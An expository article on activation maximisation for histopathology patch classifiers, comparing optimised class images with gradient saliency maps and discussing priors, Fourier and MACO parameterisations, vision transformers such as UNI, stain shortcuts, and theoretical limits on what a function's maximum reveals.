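# Activation maximisation for histopathology patch classifiers: what images optimised for a class show, and how they compare with saliency maps

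## Patch classifiers and two ways of explaining them

Activation maximisation is a technique for examining a trained neural network. An optimisation procedure keeps the network's weights fixed and repeatedly adjusts an input image to raise a chosen quantity inside the network as far as it can. When that quantity is the score for one class, the resulting image is a class visualisation. In histopathology, the study of diseased tissue under the microscope, researchers have applied the technique to patch classifiers, which sort small squares of tissue into categories such as tumour, muscle or mucus. They hope the optimised image will show which visual patterns the network associates with each category. A saliency map, the more common tool in this field, is a heat map over one real image that marks the pixels with the most effect on the score.

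### From slide to patch

The tissue on a pathology slide is a few micrometres thick and nearly colourless until a laboratory stains it. The routine stain combines two dyes, haematoxylin and eosin (H&E). Haematoxylin colours cell nuclei blue to purple, and eosin colours most of the rest pink, especially the proteins in the body of the cell and the fibres between cells. Pathologists use the blue to judge the size, shape and crowding of the nuclei, and the pink to see much of the surrounding architecture.

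A scanner then turns the slide into a digital image. *Survey of XAI in digital pathology* (Pocevičiūtė, Eilertsen and Lundström, 2020) notes that these images are typically gigapixels in size, far more than an image classifier can process at once, so software cuts them into patches. In *A General-Purpose Self-Supervised Model for Computational Pathology*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2023) used software that finds the tissue on a low-resolution copy by its colour saturation (bare glass has almost none), smooths the outlines, and cuts the area inside them into non-overlapping squares of 256 by 256 pixels. They kept about 800 squares per slide.

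For *Predicting survival from colorectal cancer histology slides using deep learning*, Kather, Krisam and colleagues (2019) instead outlined regions of a single tissue type by hand. From these they extracted patches of 224 by 224 pixels at half a micrometre per pixel, so each patch covers 112 by 112 micrometres. A lymphocyte, a small immune cell 7 to 10 micrometres across, is about 14 to 20 pixels wide in such a patch, and a single gland can fill the frame. A classifier of these patches cannot use whole structures larger than about a tenth of a millimetre, and no explanation of the classifier can show them, although pathologists nearly always consider small and large structures together.

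Differences in laboratory staining and in scanners can make the same tissue look redder or bluer. Kather and colleagues found that subtle differences in the red and blue hues of their original images biased the classification, and they adjusted all patches to a common colour standard using Macenko's method. This is a mild case of a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data without being the pathology of interest.

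### From patch to logits

The network receives a colour patch of 224 by 224 pixels as 150,528 numbers, one for each pixel in each of three colour channels. Most work on tissue uses one of two kinds of network.

A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. At each position, the filter multiplies the pixel values beneath it by its weights and adds up the products. Most designs then set negative results to zero. The next layer applies its own filters to the previous layer's outputs. Some layers also shrink the grid of outputs, so that deeper filters respond to larger and more complicated patterns. The last layers combine these outputs into one number per class.

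A vision transformer first divides the patch into smaller squares. With squares of 16 by 16 pixels, a 224-pixel patch yields 196 squares, in 14 rows of 14. The network turns each square into a vector, called a token, and adds one extra token, the class token, which does not correspond to any square. In every layer, each token takes in a weighted mixture of information from all the others, with weights that the network computes from the tokens themselves. After the last layer, the class token holds a summary of the whole patch, which a final linear layer converts into one number per class.

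In both designs these final numbers are the logits. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. To get probabilities the classifier applies the softmax function. If $S_c$ is the logit for class $c$, then

$$P_c = \frac{\exp(S_c)}{\sum_j \exp(S_j)},$$

where the sum runs over all classes. Suppose a classifier with three classes gives a patch the logits 5 for tumour, 2 for stroma (the supporting tissue around a tumour) and 1 for muscle. The probabilities come to about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. Now let the stroma logit fall to −3 and leave the others alone. The probability of tumour climbs to 0.98, though the tumour logit has not moved. This matters for activation maximisation, because an image can reach a high probability for tumour simply by looking very unlike stroma.

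### Two questions, one gradient

People who ask for an explanation of a patch classifier may want to know what kinds of input raise a class's logit, or what in a particular patch drove its score. The first question is about the class and can be asked without reference to any particular patch. The second is about one image, and the answer may be quite different for another patch of the same class.

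The pathology literature makes much the same distinction. Pocevičiūtė and colleagues classify saliency maps as "explaining predictions" and activation maximisation as "explaining inner workings". Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, observe that explanation methods in computational pathology mostly concern individual predictions, and argue that such methods do not directly reveal what defines a class or what several classes share. Which kind of explanation is useful depends on the task. Pocevičiūtė and colleagues give the example of a pathologist who thinks a region is probably malignant although the software has marked it benign, and who therefore needs an explanation for that region. A developer who suspects that a model has learned one hospital's stain colour needs to know what the model associates with the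 class as a whole.

Both methods use the gradient of a class's logit with respect to the input pixels, with the network's weights held fixed. If $S_c(I)$ is the logit of class $c$ for the image $I$, this gradient is $\partial S_c / \partial I$. It contains one number for each of the 150,528 input values, and each number is the rate at which the logit changes when that value alone changes slightly. Back-propagation computes all of them in one backward pass through the network. Training uses the same algorithm to compute gradients with respect to the weights.

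Activation maximisation uses this gradient to change the image. It starts from random noise or a flat image $I_0$, moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises the logit, computes a fresh gradient at the new image, and repeats:

$$I_{t+1} = I_t + \eta \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_t},$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step. Gustav and colleagues ran 8,192 such iterations for each class. In practice researchers also add priors, constraints or penalties that steer the image towards looking natural.

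The gradient saliency map uses the gradient to colour an image. It takes a real patch $I_0$, computes the gradient once, and leaves the patch as it was. The value of the map at row $i$ and column $j$ is

$$M_{ij} = \max_k \left| \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I_{ijk}} \right|_{I_0},$$

with $k$ running over the three colour channels. A bright spot marks a pixel where a small change would move the logit a lot. Because of the absolute value the map has no sign, so it cannot tell a reader whether a darker nucleus at that spot would have raised the score or lowered it. (Grad-CAM and other saliency methods build their heat maps in other ways.)

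Class visualisation and saliency maps give practically the same result when the classifier's logit is a weighted sum of the pixels, $S_c(I) = w \cdot I + b$. The gradient is then $w$ for every image, so every patch gets the same saliency map, the magnitudes of $w$. Class visualisation maximises the logit minus a penalty $\lambda \lVert I \rVert^2$, which stops the pixel values from growing without limit. Setting the derivative $w - 2\lambda I$ to zero gives $I = w/(2\lambda)$. The two results therefore differ only in scale and in the signs of the weights, which the saliency map discards.

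Deep networks are far from linear, so their gradient differs from one image to the next. A saliency map therefore describes the network's behaviour only close to one real patch, where a linear approximation still holds. Activation maximisation follows the changing gradient over thousands of steps. The resulting image represents the class rather than a particular patch, and it may be very different from any tissue in the training data.

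### Where the methods come from

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, gave activation maximisation its name. At the time researchers could display the weights of a network's first layer as small pictures, but had no such simple view of the deeper layers. One option was to collect the real inputs that excited a unit most. Erhan and colleagues pointed out that this leaves open how many inputs to keep and what they have in common, and that nothing obliges anyone to search only among real inputs. They looked instead for

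$$x^* = \arg\max_{\lVert x \rVert = \rho} h_{ij}(\theta, x),$$

that is, the input $x$ of fixed overall size $\rho$ that gives the highest activation $h_{ij}$ of unit $i$ in layer $j$, with the network's parameters $\theta$ held constant.

Their networks had three hidden layers and were trained without labels on handwritten digits or 12-by-12-pixel pieces of photographs. They visualised hidden units rather than classes. To their surprise, most of nine random starting points led to roughly the same pattern for a given unit, although the optimisation is not guaranteed to have a single maximum. They claimed this only for the cases they had tried, and it may not hold for a large tissue classifier.

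Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, brought the technique to image classifiers, using a convolutional network trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. Because the network was trained on labels, its last layer had one output for each class, which made it easy to choose a unit to maximise. They replaced the fixed size with the squared penalty used in the linear example above, and maximised the logit rather than the probability for the reason the stroma example illustrates. When they maximised the probability instead, the images were less distinct.

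The same paper introduced the gradient saliency map for these networks. Simonyan and colleagues tested the maps quantitatively by using them as the starting point for locating objects in photographs. The top-5 error was 46.4 per cent, against 29.9 per cent for the winner of that year's competition, whose system, unlike theirs, was trained with location labels. They supported the class images only with a figure for readers to inspect.

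### The data and the models

The collection of patches that Kather and colleagues made, NCT-CRC-HE-100K, has become a standard test bed. It holds 100,000 patches from 86 slides of human cancer tissue, in nine classes:

- fat
- background
- debris
- lymphocytes
- mucus
- smooth muscle
- normal colon lining
- cancer-associated stroma
- the epithelium of colorectal cancer, meaning the tumour cells themselves

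The test set is a separate 7,180 patches from other patients. The paper reports 25 patients in that set, but the dataset's own page, *100,000 histological images of human colorectal cancer and healthy tissue* (2018), reports 50. The page also provides a version without colour adjustment, which keeps the original stain differences.

Kather and colleagues trained five convolutional networks on the collection. The best, VGG19, correctly classified 98.7 per cent of held-out patches from the same collection and 94.3 per cent of the separate test set. Most of its errors were between muscle and stroma, which are both fibrous, or between lymphocytes and debris, because inflammatory cells often invade dead tissue. A class visualisation of muscle that looks like stroma might therefore reflect a real similarity between the tissues.

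The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA) is a public archive with about 29,000 H&E slides of 32 cancer types, contributed by many institutions. Gustav and colleagues chose eleven cancer types, including melanoma, prostate cancer and two kinds of kidney cancer, from a set of 1.6 million patches taken from the archive's annotated tumour regions. Every patch is tumour, so the classifier has to tell one cancer from another, which is harder than telling tumour from muscle. The researchers did not normalise the patches' colours, so the network could use differences in staining between the contributing hospitals as a shortcut.

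Camelyon17 is one of the Camelyon collections, which Litjens, Bandi and colleagues (2018) describe in *1399 H&E-stained sentinel lymph node sections of breast cancer patients*. The task is to find breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes. Camelyon17 has 1,000 slides from five medical centres in the Netherlands, half for training and half for testing. *A generalized deep learning framework for whole-slide image segmentation and analysis* reports that 182 of the 500 training slides contain metastases and that pathologists outlined the tumour in detail on 50 slides. Because the slides come from five centres, researchers can check whether a classifier has learned to recognise tumour or the look of a particular laboratory's slides.

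Chen and colleagues built UNI as a foundation model, which is a large network pretrained on many slides so that others can reuse its features for other tasks. It is a vision transformer with 24 layers, pretrained on just over 100 million patches from 100,426 slides, most of them from two Boston hospitals. The pretraining used no diagnoses. One part of it gives two copies of the network differently altered views of the same patch and trains one copy to match the other's class-token output. Another part hides some of the patch's small squares and trains the network to predict their content from the rest. Chen and colleagues left TCGA out so that tests on TCGA would be tests on unseen slides. UNI is no longer the largest such model. *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology diagnosis and analysis* lists Virchow, pretrained on about 1.5 million slides, and Virchow2, pretrained on 3.1 million.

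Gustav and colleagues turned UNI into a patch classifier by freezing it and training a single linear layer on top. If $f(I)$ is the feature vector that UNI computes for a patch, the logit is

$$S_c(I) = w_c \cdot f(I) + b_c,$$

and the classes differ only in their weights $w_c$ and the constant $b_c$. To maximise the logit is to search for an image whose features lie as far as possible in the direction $w_c$. The labels of the new task choose the direction, but the features themselves come from UNI's pretraining, which involved no labels at all. A class visualisation from such a classifier is thus in large part a picture of UNI. Kather and colleagues, by contrast, took a VGG19 pretrained on ordinary photographs and retrained every layer on tissue, so in their network the nine labels could reshape the features as well.

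## How gradient ascent on a class logit produces an image

Activation maximisation needs only a trained classifier, a starting image and a step size. With nothing else added, it usually ends in an image that scores very highly and looks like static, and most of the craft goes into preventing this. The usual approach is to subtract a penalty from the logit and look for

$$I^* = \arg\max_I \; S_c(I) - \lambda R(I).$$

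$R(I)$ increases as the image becomes less natural, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. Fel, Boissin and colleagues note in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) that it is hard to find an $R$ that matches the structure of natural images, so researchers use stand-ins, such as how much neighbouring pixels differ.

Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, sets out a typical version of the loop, which alters the image before each gradient step. At every iteration the program adds a 16-pixel border, shifts the image at random by up to 8 pixels, rescales and rotates it slightly, and crops it back to 224 by 224 pixels. It computes the logit from the altered copy but updates the original. Flovik maximised features that a sparse autoencoder had found. This is a small second network that re-expresses a classifier's internal activations as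 a list in which only a few entries differ from zero at a time. With a class logit as the target, the loop looks like this:

```
image ← random noise (224 × 224 pixels, 3 channels)
repeat T times:
    view     ← image, randomly shifted, rotated and rescaled
    logit    ← classifier(view)[c]              # forward pass
    score    ← logit − λ · R(image)
    gradient ← d(score) / d(image)              # backward pass
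    image    ← image + η · gradient
return image
```

Flovik's example optimises an image for a feature that responds to golf balls. The noise first forms vague circles, which later become recognisable golf balls. A different random start can produce a different image, so Gustav and colleagues show a grid of independently optimised images for each tissue class.

### Logit or probability

Suppose a classifier with three classes gives an image the logits 3, 1 and 1, so the first class has a probability of 0.79. Raising the first logit to 4 increases that probability to 0.91. Lowering the other two logits to 0 instead has the same effect, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. A search that maximises the probability can therefore succeed by lowering the other classes' logits, as in the earlier example of tumour and stroma.

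The gradient of the probability shows how much of the effort goes that way:

$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial I} = P_c \sum_{j \neq c} P_j \left( \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I} - \frac{\partial S_j}{\partial I} \right).$$

The gradient of the softmax probability is a weighted sum of the gradients of the logits. When the target class has a logit of 3 and its two rivals have logits of 1, the weights are 0.17 for the class and −0.08 for each rival, so suppressing the two rivals counts for as much as strengthening the class. The weights shrink as the probability approaches one. At a probability of 0.999, the weight for the class is 0.001 and the image hardly changes, even if it doesn't yet show anything recognisable. The gradient of the logit alone does not shrink in this way.

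In Gustav and colleagues' experiments, raw logits also produced the most coherent and recognisable images of tissue. But maximising one class's logit places no constraint on the other logits. Muscle and stroma both consist of pink fibres with spindle-shaped cells, so an image may raise both logits, and it is as good a solution for "muscle" as one that raises the muscle logit alone. A developer who wants to know what separates the two can instead maximise the difference $S_{\text{muscle}} - S_{\text{stroma}}$.

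### The search without a prior

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) is the classic demonstration of what an unrestrained search finds. It used gradient ascent or an evolutionary algorithm to search for images that convolutional networks would assign to a class with high confidence. The networks had been trained on handwritten digits or on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The searches produced images that people could not recognise but that the networks classified with 99.99 per cent confidence, including white static labelled as a lion.

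The problem persists in newer networks. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) worked with ResNet50, a 50-layer convolutional network, in *Probing the Probes*. They report that plain optimisation often produces high-frequency artefacts (patterns that alternate over a few pixels), much like those in adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to mislead a classifier.

The large number of pixels explains much of this. For small changes to an image, the change in the logit is approximately the sum, over all 150,528 input values, of each value's change times its gradient. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the gradient averages 0.01 in size, and the optimiser changes every value by 0.01 in the direction that raises the logit, each value contributes only 0.0001 on average, but together they raise the logit by about 15. That is more than enough to make an unlikely class nearly certain,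 yet each value has changed by only about 2.5 of the 255 brightness levels in an ordinary image, which a person would barely notice. Neighbouring pixels need not change in the same direction, so the accumulated changes look like static.

Fel and colleagues link the static to this sensitivity to small changes, and note that the static appears less often in networks trained to withstand adversarial examples. For other networks, reducing it requires changing the search itself.

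### Penalties and random transformations

The oldest remedies are penalties on the image. Flovik uses two of them together, the squared penalty $\lVert I \rVert^2$ from the linear example (the L2 penalty) and total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbours:

$$TV(I) = \sum_{k} \sum_{i,j} \sqrt{(I_{i+1,j,k} - I_{i,j,k})^2 + (I_{i,j+1,k} - I_{i,j,k})^2},$$

with $i$ and $j$ running over rows and columns and $k$ over colour channels.

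If half the pixels in a one-channel, 224 by 224 image are black (0) and half are white (1), the L2 penalty is 25,088 however they are arranged. The total variation is 223 when the white pixels fill the right half, because only the boundary contributes, but about 70,000 when black and white alternate like a chessboard. The total variation penalty is therefore the one that removes static, while L2 mainly keeps the colours within bounds.

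Fel and colleagues point out that total variation penalties, and the related method of blurring the image at every step, also suppress real fine detail such as edges. In tissue, some of this detail matters for diagnosis, such as the clumps of chromatin in a lymphocyte's nucleus, which cover only a few pixels each. If a class visualisation shows smooth nuclei, the reader cannot tell whether the network does not use chromatin or smoothing removed it.

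Most classifiers receive colours that have been normalised by subtracting ImageNet's average colour and dividing by its standard deviation, and Gustav and colleagues normalised their patches the same way. In these units, zero is a dull brownish grey and white lies between 2.2 and 2.6 in every channel. An L2 penalty therefore pulls the image towards grey and penalises white more than any other colour, which is a problem for stained slides because fat on them consists mostly of white vacuoles. Simonyan and colleagues measured the penalty from the average of their own training images, and anyone who uses it on tissue could likewise measure it from the average tissue patch.

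Random transformations have a different effect. The program no longer maximises the logit of one image but its average over many altered copies:

$$\max_I \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[ S_c(\tau(I)) \big],$$

where $\tau$ is a randomly drawn shift, rotation or rescaling. Static raises the logit only when each pixel lines up exactly with the network's filters. Shift a one-pixel chessboard by one pixel and it becomes its own negative, so the gradients from different copies largely cancel. A gland gives much the same logit wherever it lies, and its gradients add up. The surviving patterns are larger than the shifts, and they often repeat across the image.

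Most of these transformations come from work on photographs, and not all of them suit tissue. Rotation is harmless, since tissue on a slide has no right way up, and Gustav and colleagues had already trained their classifiers on rotated and flipped patches. Rescaling is more doubtful, because every patch in a dataset such as NCT-CRC-HE-100K has the same magnification and pathologists look at the size of the nuclei. Randomly enlarging and shrinking the image during the search favours patterns that score well at any size in that range, which makes it harder to tell whether the network uses nuclear size.

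### Searching among waves instead of pixels

A third remedy leaves the objective alone and changes the coordinates of the search. The Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves, from broad ones that cross the whole patch once to fine ones that alternate at every pixel. Each wave has a magnitude, which gives its strength, and a phase, which gives its position. As Fel and colleagues recount, Olah and colleagues proposed adjusting the waves rather than the pixels and boosting the broad ones:

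$$I = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(s \odot z).$$

The optimiser changes the complex numbers $z$, one per wave. The fixed factors $s$ are larger for broad waves, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ combines the waves into an image.

The factor $s$ multiplies the gradient as it passes back from the image to $z$, and multiplies the resulting change in $z$ as it passes forward to the image. In plain gradient ascent, each wave therefore changes at a rate proportional to $s^2$. A common choice makes $s$ inversely proportional to the wave's frequency. In a 224-pixel patch, the finest waves complete 112 cycles and the broadest complete one, so the finest change about 12,500 ($112^2$) times more slowly.

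The search can still reach any image, including static. The advantage over blurring is that fine detail can appear if the gradient points towards it consistently over many steps. But the result now depends on the path of the search and on when the researcher stops it. Two people can maximise the same logit of the same network and get different images because they chose different factors.

Researchers often treat colour in the same way. The red, green and blue values of a photograph rise and fall together, because most variation in photographs is in brightness. Colour decorrelation replaces the three channels with three coordinates that vary independently in a reference set of images. In plain gradient ascent, this multiplies each pixel's gradient by $\Sigma$, the 3-by-3 matrix of colour covariances in the reference set. Colour changes that are common in the reference set then happen faster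 than rare ones.

The standard software uses a $\Sigma$ computed from ImageNet. In photographs, brightness varies most, followed by the contrast between blue and orange, then the contrast between green and magenta. In stained tissue, however, eosin absorbs green light and shifts a white background towards pink, largely along the green–magenta axis. ImageNet's statistics therefore slow the optimisation along one of the main directions of colour change on an H&E slide. The resulting class visualisation could look greyer or bluer than the patches the network scores highly, and a reader might mistake this for a property of the network. Computing $\Sigma$ from tissue patches instead would take minutes.

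Normalising the network's inputs is a separate step that also uses ImageNet's mean and standard deviation. The classifier has adapted to this step because training applies it to every real patch.

The mismatch is even clearer in fluorescence microscopy. Park, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images*, trained a convolutional network on over 100,000 images of neurons grown from the cells of healthy people and patients with Parkinson's disease. The three input channels recorded dyes for nuclei, mitochondria and lysosomes, so the correlations between red, green and blue in photographs did not apply. They used activation maximisation to check features that a sparse autoencoder had extracted from the network. By their own judgement, the optimised images matched recognisable structures, such as mitochondria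 and lysosomes clustered around the nucleus.

### Fixed magnitudes

Fel and colleagues found that the Fourier method fails on large modern networks. They used it to make ten images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes with a vision transformer, then averaged the magnitudes of the waves in those images. The optimised images had much more energy in high-frequency waves than real photographs do. Images from older convolutional networks such as VGG did not have this excess. Olah and colleagues had used a dozen or more random transformations to get good images from VGG. According to Fel and colleagues, no number of transformations makes the method work on newer designs.

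Their alternative, MACO (magnitude constrained optimisation), takes the magnitudes away from the optimiser:

$$I = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi}), \qquad r = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\,|\mathcal{F}(x)|.$$

The magnitudes $r$ are averages over a set of natural images $\mathcal{D}$, such as ImageNet, and stay fixed. The optimiser can change only the phases $\varphi$, which halves the number of free values and prevents an excess of fine waves. Fel and colleagues justify this choice by experiments in which people recognised objects mainly by phase. MACO needs no $\lambda$ and only two random alterations, cropping and added noise. It also averages the gradients from all the steps to produce what is in effect a saliency map of the artificial image, showing which regions matter most by where the gradients were largest on average.

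*Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which presents MACO as its own method, claims significantly better results than the standard Fourier approach, both by eye and by measurement. Part of the measurement scores images higher when they are closer to real images of the class. That is a reasonable test of whether an image looks plausible, but a plausible image can still misrepresent the network.

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) used the method for the opposite purpose, to produce an image that brings all activations in the network's second-to-last layer to zero. When testing saliency maps, they removed regions from photographs and filled them with this neutral image.

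MACO's fixed magnitudes cause a problem for tissue patches that is less apparent with photographs. The magnitudes determine how much an image varies in total and how that variation divides between coarse and fine structure, so a single fixed set makes these the same in every class visualisation. Tissue classes differ in both. A patch of lymphocytes is full of dots about 15 pixels apart, fat has large empty spaces with thin walls, and a background patch is almost blank. MACO cannot draw a blank image, because no choice of phases makes waves of fixed strength vanish. Averaging the magnitudes over tissue instead of photographs would help a little. Separate averages for each class would help more, but the researcher would then be putting the typical texture of lymphocytes into the picture by hand, and its appearance there would not be evidence about the network.

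### Learned generators

The strongest prior is a second network that can produce only realistic images. Researchers train a generator $G$ that turns a short list of numbers $u$ into a picture, and then search over $u$:

$$u^* = \arg\max_u S_c(G(u)).$$

The result is the image $G(u^*)$. Fel and colleagues describe several variants, including some that use an autoencoder as the generator and others that optimise the pixels directly, penalising the distance between pieces of the image and the most similar pieces in a database of training images.

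These methods give convincing pictures even for large networks, but the reader can no longer separate the classifier's contribution from the generator's. For example, a tumour classifier might rely only on one hospital's bluish stain. Optimising the pixels directly might produce a bluish smear, which would at least raise suspicion. A generator trained on tumour patches cannot produce a smear, so it would return well-formed tumour glands in a bluish stain, and a pathologist would probably conclude that the classifier had learned the glands.

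Fel and colleagues compared MACO only with methods that use no learned prior, such as a generator, because a generator would inevitably score higher on any measure of realism. Gustav and colleagues also avoided generators, noting that they add components and complexity to the model under study. Several groups have nevertheless built generators for tissue, and other methods also require the internal activations an image produces to resemble those of real images.

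### What changes with vision transformers

Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, developed a method for vision transformers and tried it on 38 models. They start from noise, penalise total variation (the published formula has a plus sign before the penalty), and average over several altered copies of the image at each step. The alterations are random shifts, noise on every pixel, and ColorShift, which multiplies the colour values by a random factor between about 0.37 and 2.7 and adds a random offset to each channel.

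Random shifts probably help transformers for another reason. These networks divide their input into squares at fixed positions, and without shifts the optimiser can fit a separate pattern to each square.

ColorShift is a poor choice for finding stain shortcuts. It favours patterns that raise the target logit whatever their colour, so the finished image reveals little about whether the classifier responds more strongly to one hospital's shade of pink.

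The choice of target matters more in transformers than in convolutional networks. Ghiasi and colleagues first maximised single entries of the keys, queries and values, which each layer uses to compute how tokens mix, and got high-frequency patterns that looked alike in early and late layers. They got interpretable images when they maximised entries of the feed-forward layer, which processes each token separately. They argue that a transformer represents many concepts in the 768 entries of each ordinary token, so each entry mixes several concepts, while the feed-forward layer has enough entries (3,072) to represent concepts separately.

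Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) report results that fit this explanation in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*. For each photograph, they picked the six internal features that contributed most to the prediction and used MACO to make an image that maximises their sum. They then checked whether the image preserved what had driven the original prediction. With the raw features of a vision transformer, top-1 accuracy was only 0.11, but it rose to 0.99 when they first separated the features with a sparse autoencoder. ResNet-50 scored 0.92 with raw features and somewhat less with the autoencoder. A class logit uses every entry of the class token rather than six, with weights learned for that class, so the vision transformer's low accuracy with raw features need not carry over to class visualisations.

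A class logit depends on the image only through the class token. To test when that token takes in information from the image, Ghiasi and colleagues kept it apart from the image tokens until the last of 12 layers. The network still classified 78.6 per cent of ImageNet's validation images correctly, against 84.2 per cent normally. They also applied the final classification layer to the tokens of individual squares, and it was right 75.8 per cent of the time on average. So after the last layer, every token carries roughly the same summary of the whole image. This suggests that in activation maximisation a pattern can raise the logit from almost any position, which may encourage images that repeat one motif across the frame. Such repetition suits muscle or fat better than a picture of a dog.

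Ghiasi and colleagues concluded that the class token gathers global information mostly at the end of the network. Their experiment shows that the network can work without the token in earlier layers, but not that the token is empty there. In the pathology foundation model UNI, the token evidently does hold information earlier, because Gustav and colleagues found that class tokens from layer 14 of 24 already grouped patches by tissue type.

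Fel and colleagues found that images optimised for a transformer contain too much high-frequency information, although Ghiasi and colleagues report that transformers depend on it far less than convolutional networks do and still classify well without it. Both findings can be true because broad structure is enough to classify real photographs correctly, while optimisation can produce high-frequency patterns that occur in no photograph but still raise the logit.

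### The recipe for UNI

Gustav and colleagues applied these methods to tissue in 2026. They trained the linear layer on top of the frozen UNI for up to 50 passes through the data. They estimated accuracy by training on five splits of the data, but made all the visualisations for a task from a single model, the best checkpoint from the first split. The classifier's accuracy was 0.92 on NCT-CRC-HE-100K and 0.86 on the eleven TCGA cancer types.

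Training randomly varied the brightness, contrast and saturation of the patches, which should make the classifier less dependent on those differences between slides. It did not vary hue, so the classifier could still use redder or bluer staining as a shortcut in the unnormalised TCGA patches.

For each class, they then started from a random image in the Fourier parameterisation and maximised the raw logit. The optimisation consistently converged within the 8,192 iterations. The published objective has no penalty term, so the images must look like tissue because of the Fourier coordinates, UNI's own features, or settings that appear only in the code.

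According to Fel and colleagues, the ordinary Fourier method should fail on a large vision transformer such as UNI, yet Gustav and colleagues obtained recognisable images of tissue with it. This may be partly because most tissue classes are textures, which are recognisable from any fragment, whereas a shark needs a body with its parts in the right places. UNI's pretraining may also matter, since learning to match differently altered views of a patch could make the class token less sensitive to static. Nobody has yet separated the two explanations, for instance by running the same procedure on a transformer pretrained on photographs and given a linear layer to classify tissue.

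Gustav and colleagues list the optimisation strategy among the things that affect their images, and they suggest testing other random starts and settings in future work.

### What the linear layer makes the search look for

The logit of the UNI classifier is $w_c \cdot f(I) + b_c$, with $f(I)$ the class token, a vector of 1,024 numbers. Written with lengths and an angle, it becomes

$$S_c(I) = \lVert w_c \rVert \, \lVert f(I) \rVert \cos\theta + b_c,$$

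where $\theta$ is the angle between the class token and the weight vector $w_c$. The constant $b_c$ and the length of $w_c$ do not depend on the image. The optimiser can only lengthen the token or turn it towards $w_c$. UNI, like most vision transformers, ends with a normalisation step that rescales the token to a standard spread, so its length cannot grow without limit. What remains is mostly turning. The search looks for an image whose class token points along $w_c$.

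Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues visualise directions inside ResNet50 by maximising $f(I) \cdot v / \lVert f(I) \rVert$ for a chosen direction $v$. Dividing by the norm removes the length of $f(I)$ from the objective, so only the angle between $f(I)$ and $v$ is optimised.

The gradient that drives the search is

$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I} = J(I)^{\top} w_c,$$

with $J(I)$ the matrix of derivatives of UNI's 1,024 outputs with respect to the 150,528 input values. The shape of $J$ shows why priors have so much influence. Around any image there are at least 149,504 independent ways to change the pixels that leave the class token the same, to a first approximation. The logit cannot distinguish between the resulting images. The random start, the coordinates and any penalties decide which of them the reader gets to see.

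The classifier's predictions also don't fully determine $w_c$. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same vector to every class's weights leaves the predictions unchanged. Suppose a classifier has two classes, muscle and stroma, and two features, one for pink fibres and one for muscle-like nuclei. Its weights could be $(1, 1)$ for muscle and $(1, -1)$ for stroma. Subtracting $(1, 0)$ from both gives $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$ without changing any patch's probabilities. But maximising the muscle logit produces an image with both fibres and nuclei under the first set of weights, while only nuclei affect the logit under the second.

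The version a classifier learns depends on its starting weights and the optimiser. Gustav and colleagues trained with AdamW, which normally pulls weights towards zero and so favours the second version, where features common to all classes drop out. This qualifies the argument for maximising logits rather than probabilities. Maximising a raw logit does not reward lowering the scores of other classes, but comparison with those classes during training has already shaped $w_c$.

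The direction can also contain things that merely accompany the class. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues showed this for linear classifiers trained on ResNet50's activations to detect 148 kinds of object, with 50 positive and 50 negative photographs for each. Their image of the "car" direction appeared to contain road and vegetation as well. They then trained a second set of classifiers, using as positives only photographs that the first set had wrongly classified as containing the object. These classifiers still averaged 74 per cent accuracy, against 81 per cent for the originals, and their directions were similar to the originals' (an average cosine of 0.62). After they removed the shared component from the "car" direction, road and vegetation were much less prominent in the image.

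Activation maximisation showed that the classifiers relied on surroundings, which was hard to tell from their accuracy. The linear layer on UNI is the same kind of classifier, but it was trained on 100,000 patches instead of 100 photographs, which leaves less room for accidental correlations. However, those patches come from only 86 slides, and all the patches from one slide share the same stain, scanner and patient.

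## What the maximum of a function can tell about the function

Even if the optimisation finds the image with the highest tumour logit of all possible images, that image only shows where the function peaks. It may reveal little about how the classifier will respond to the next real patch, which is usually what people want to know. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) worked out mathematically how little the maximum can guarantee.

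### Predicting a response from its extremes

In this setup, a function $f$ takes an image with pixel values between 0 and 1 and returns a number between 0 and 1, such as a class probability or a rescaled activation. The user receives the image $x_{\max}$ with the highest response, the image $x_{\min}$ with the lowest, and the two responses $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$. This is more information than a class visualisation gives, since that shows only the maximum. The user must then predict $f(x)$ for new images using any rule, and the rule's error is its largest error on any image.

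One rule is to ignore the two images and always answer with the midpoint between the lowest and highest responses. The error is never more than half the difference between those responses (Proposition 1). If a probability runs from 0.02 to 0.98, a user who always answers 0.5 is never off by more than 0.48.

By Theorem 1, no rule that uses only the two images and their values can guarantee an error below half the range. For every rule and every function $f$, some other function $f'$ has the same two images and values, but the rule's prediction for $f'$ is wrong by at least half the range on some image. The proof uses two functions on a line, both with a minimum at 0 and a maximum at 1. One stays at its minimum until the halfway point and then rises, while the other rises immediately, reaches its maximum at the halfway point and stays there. At that point, one function is at its minimum and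 the other at its maximum, so any prediction is wrong by at least half the range for at least one of them. Both functions are piecewise linear, so a neural network can reproduce them exactly.

Theorem 2 concerns an easier task, deciding whether $f(x)$ is closer to the maximum or the minimum. The same pair of functions is a counterexample to any rule for this task too.

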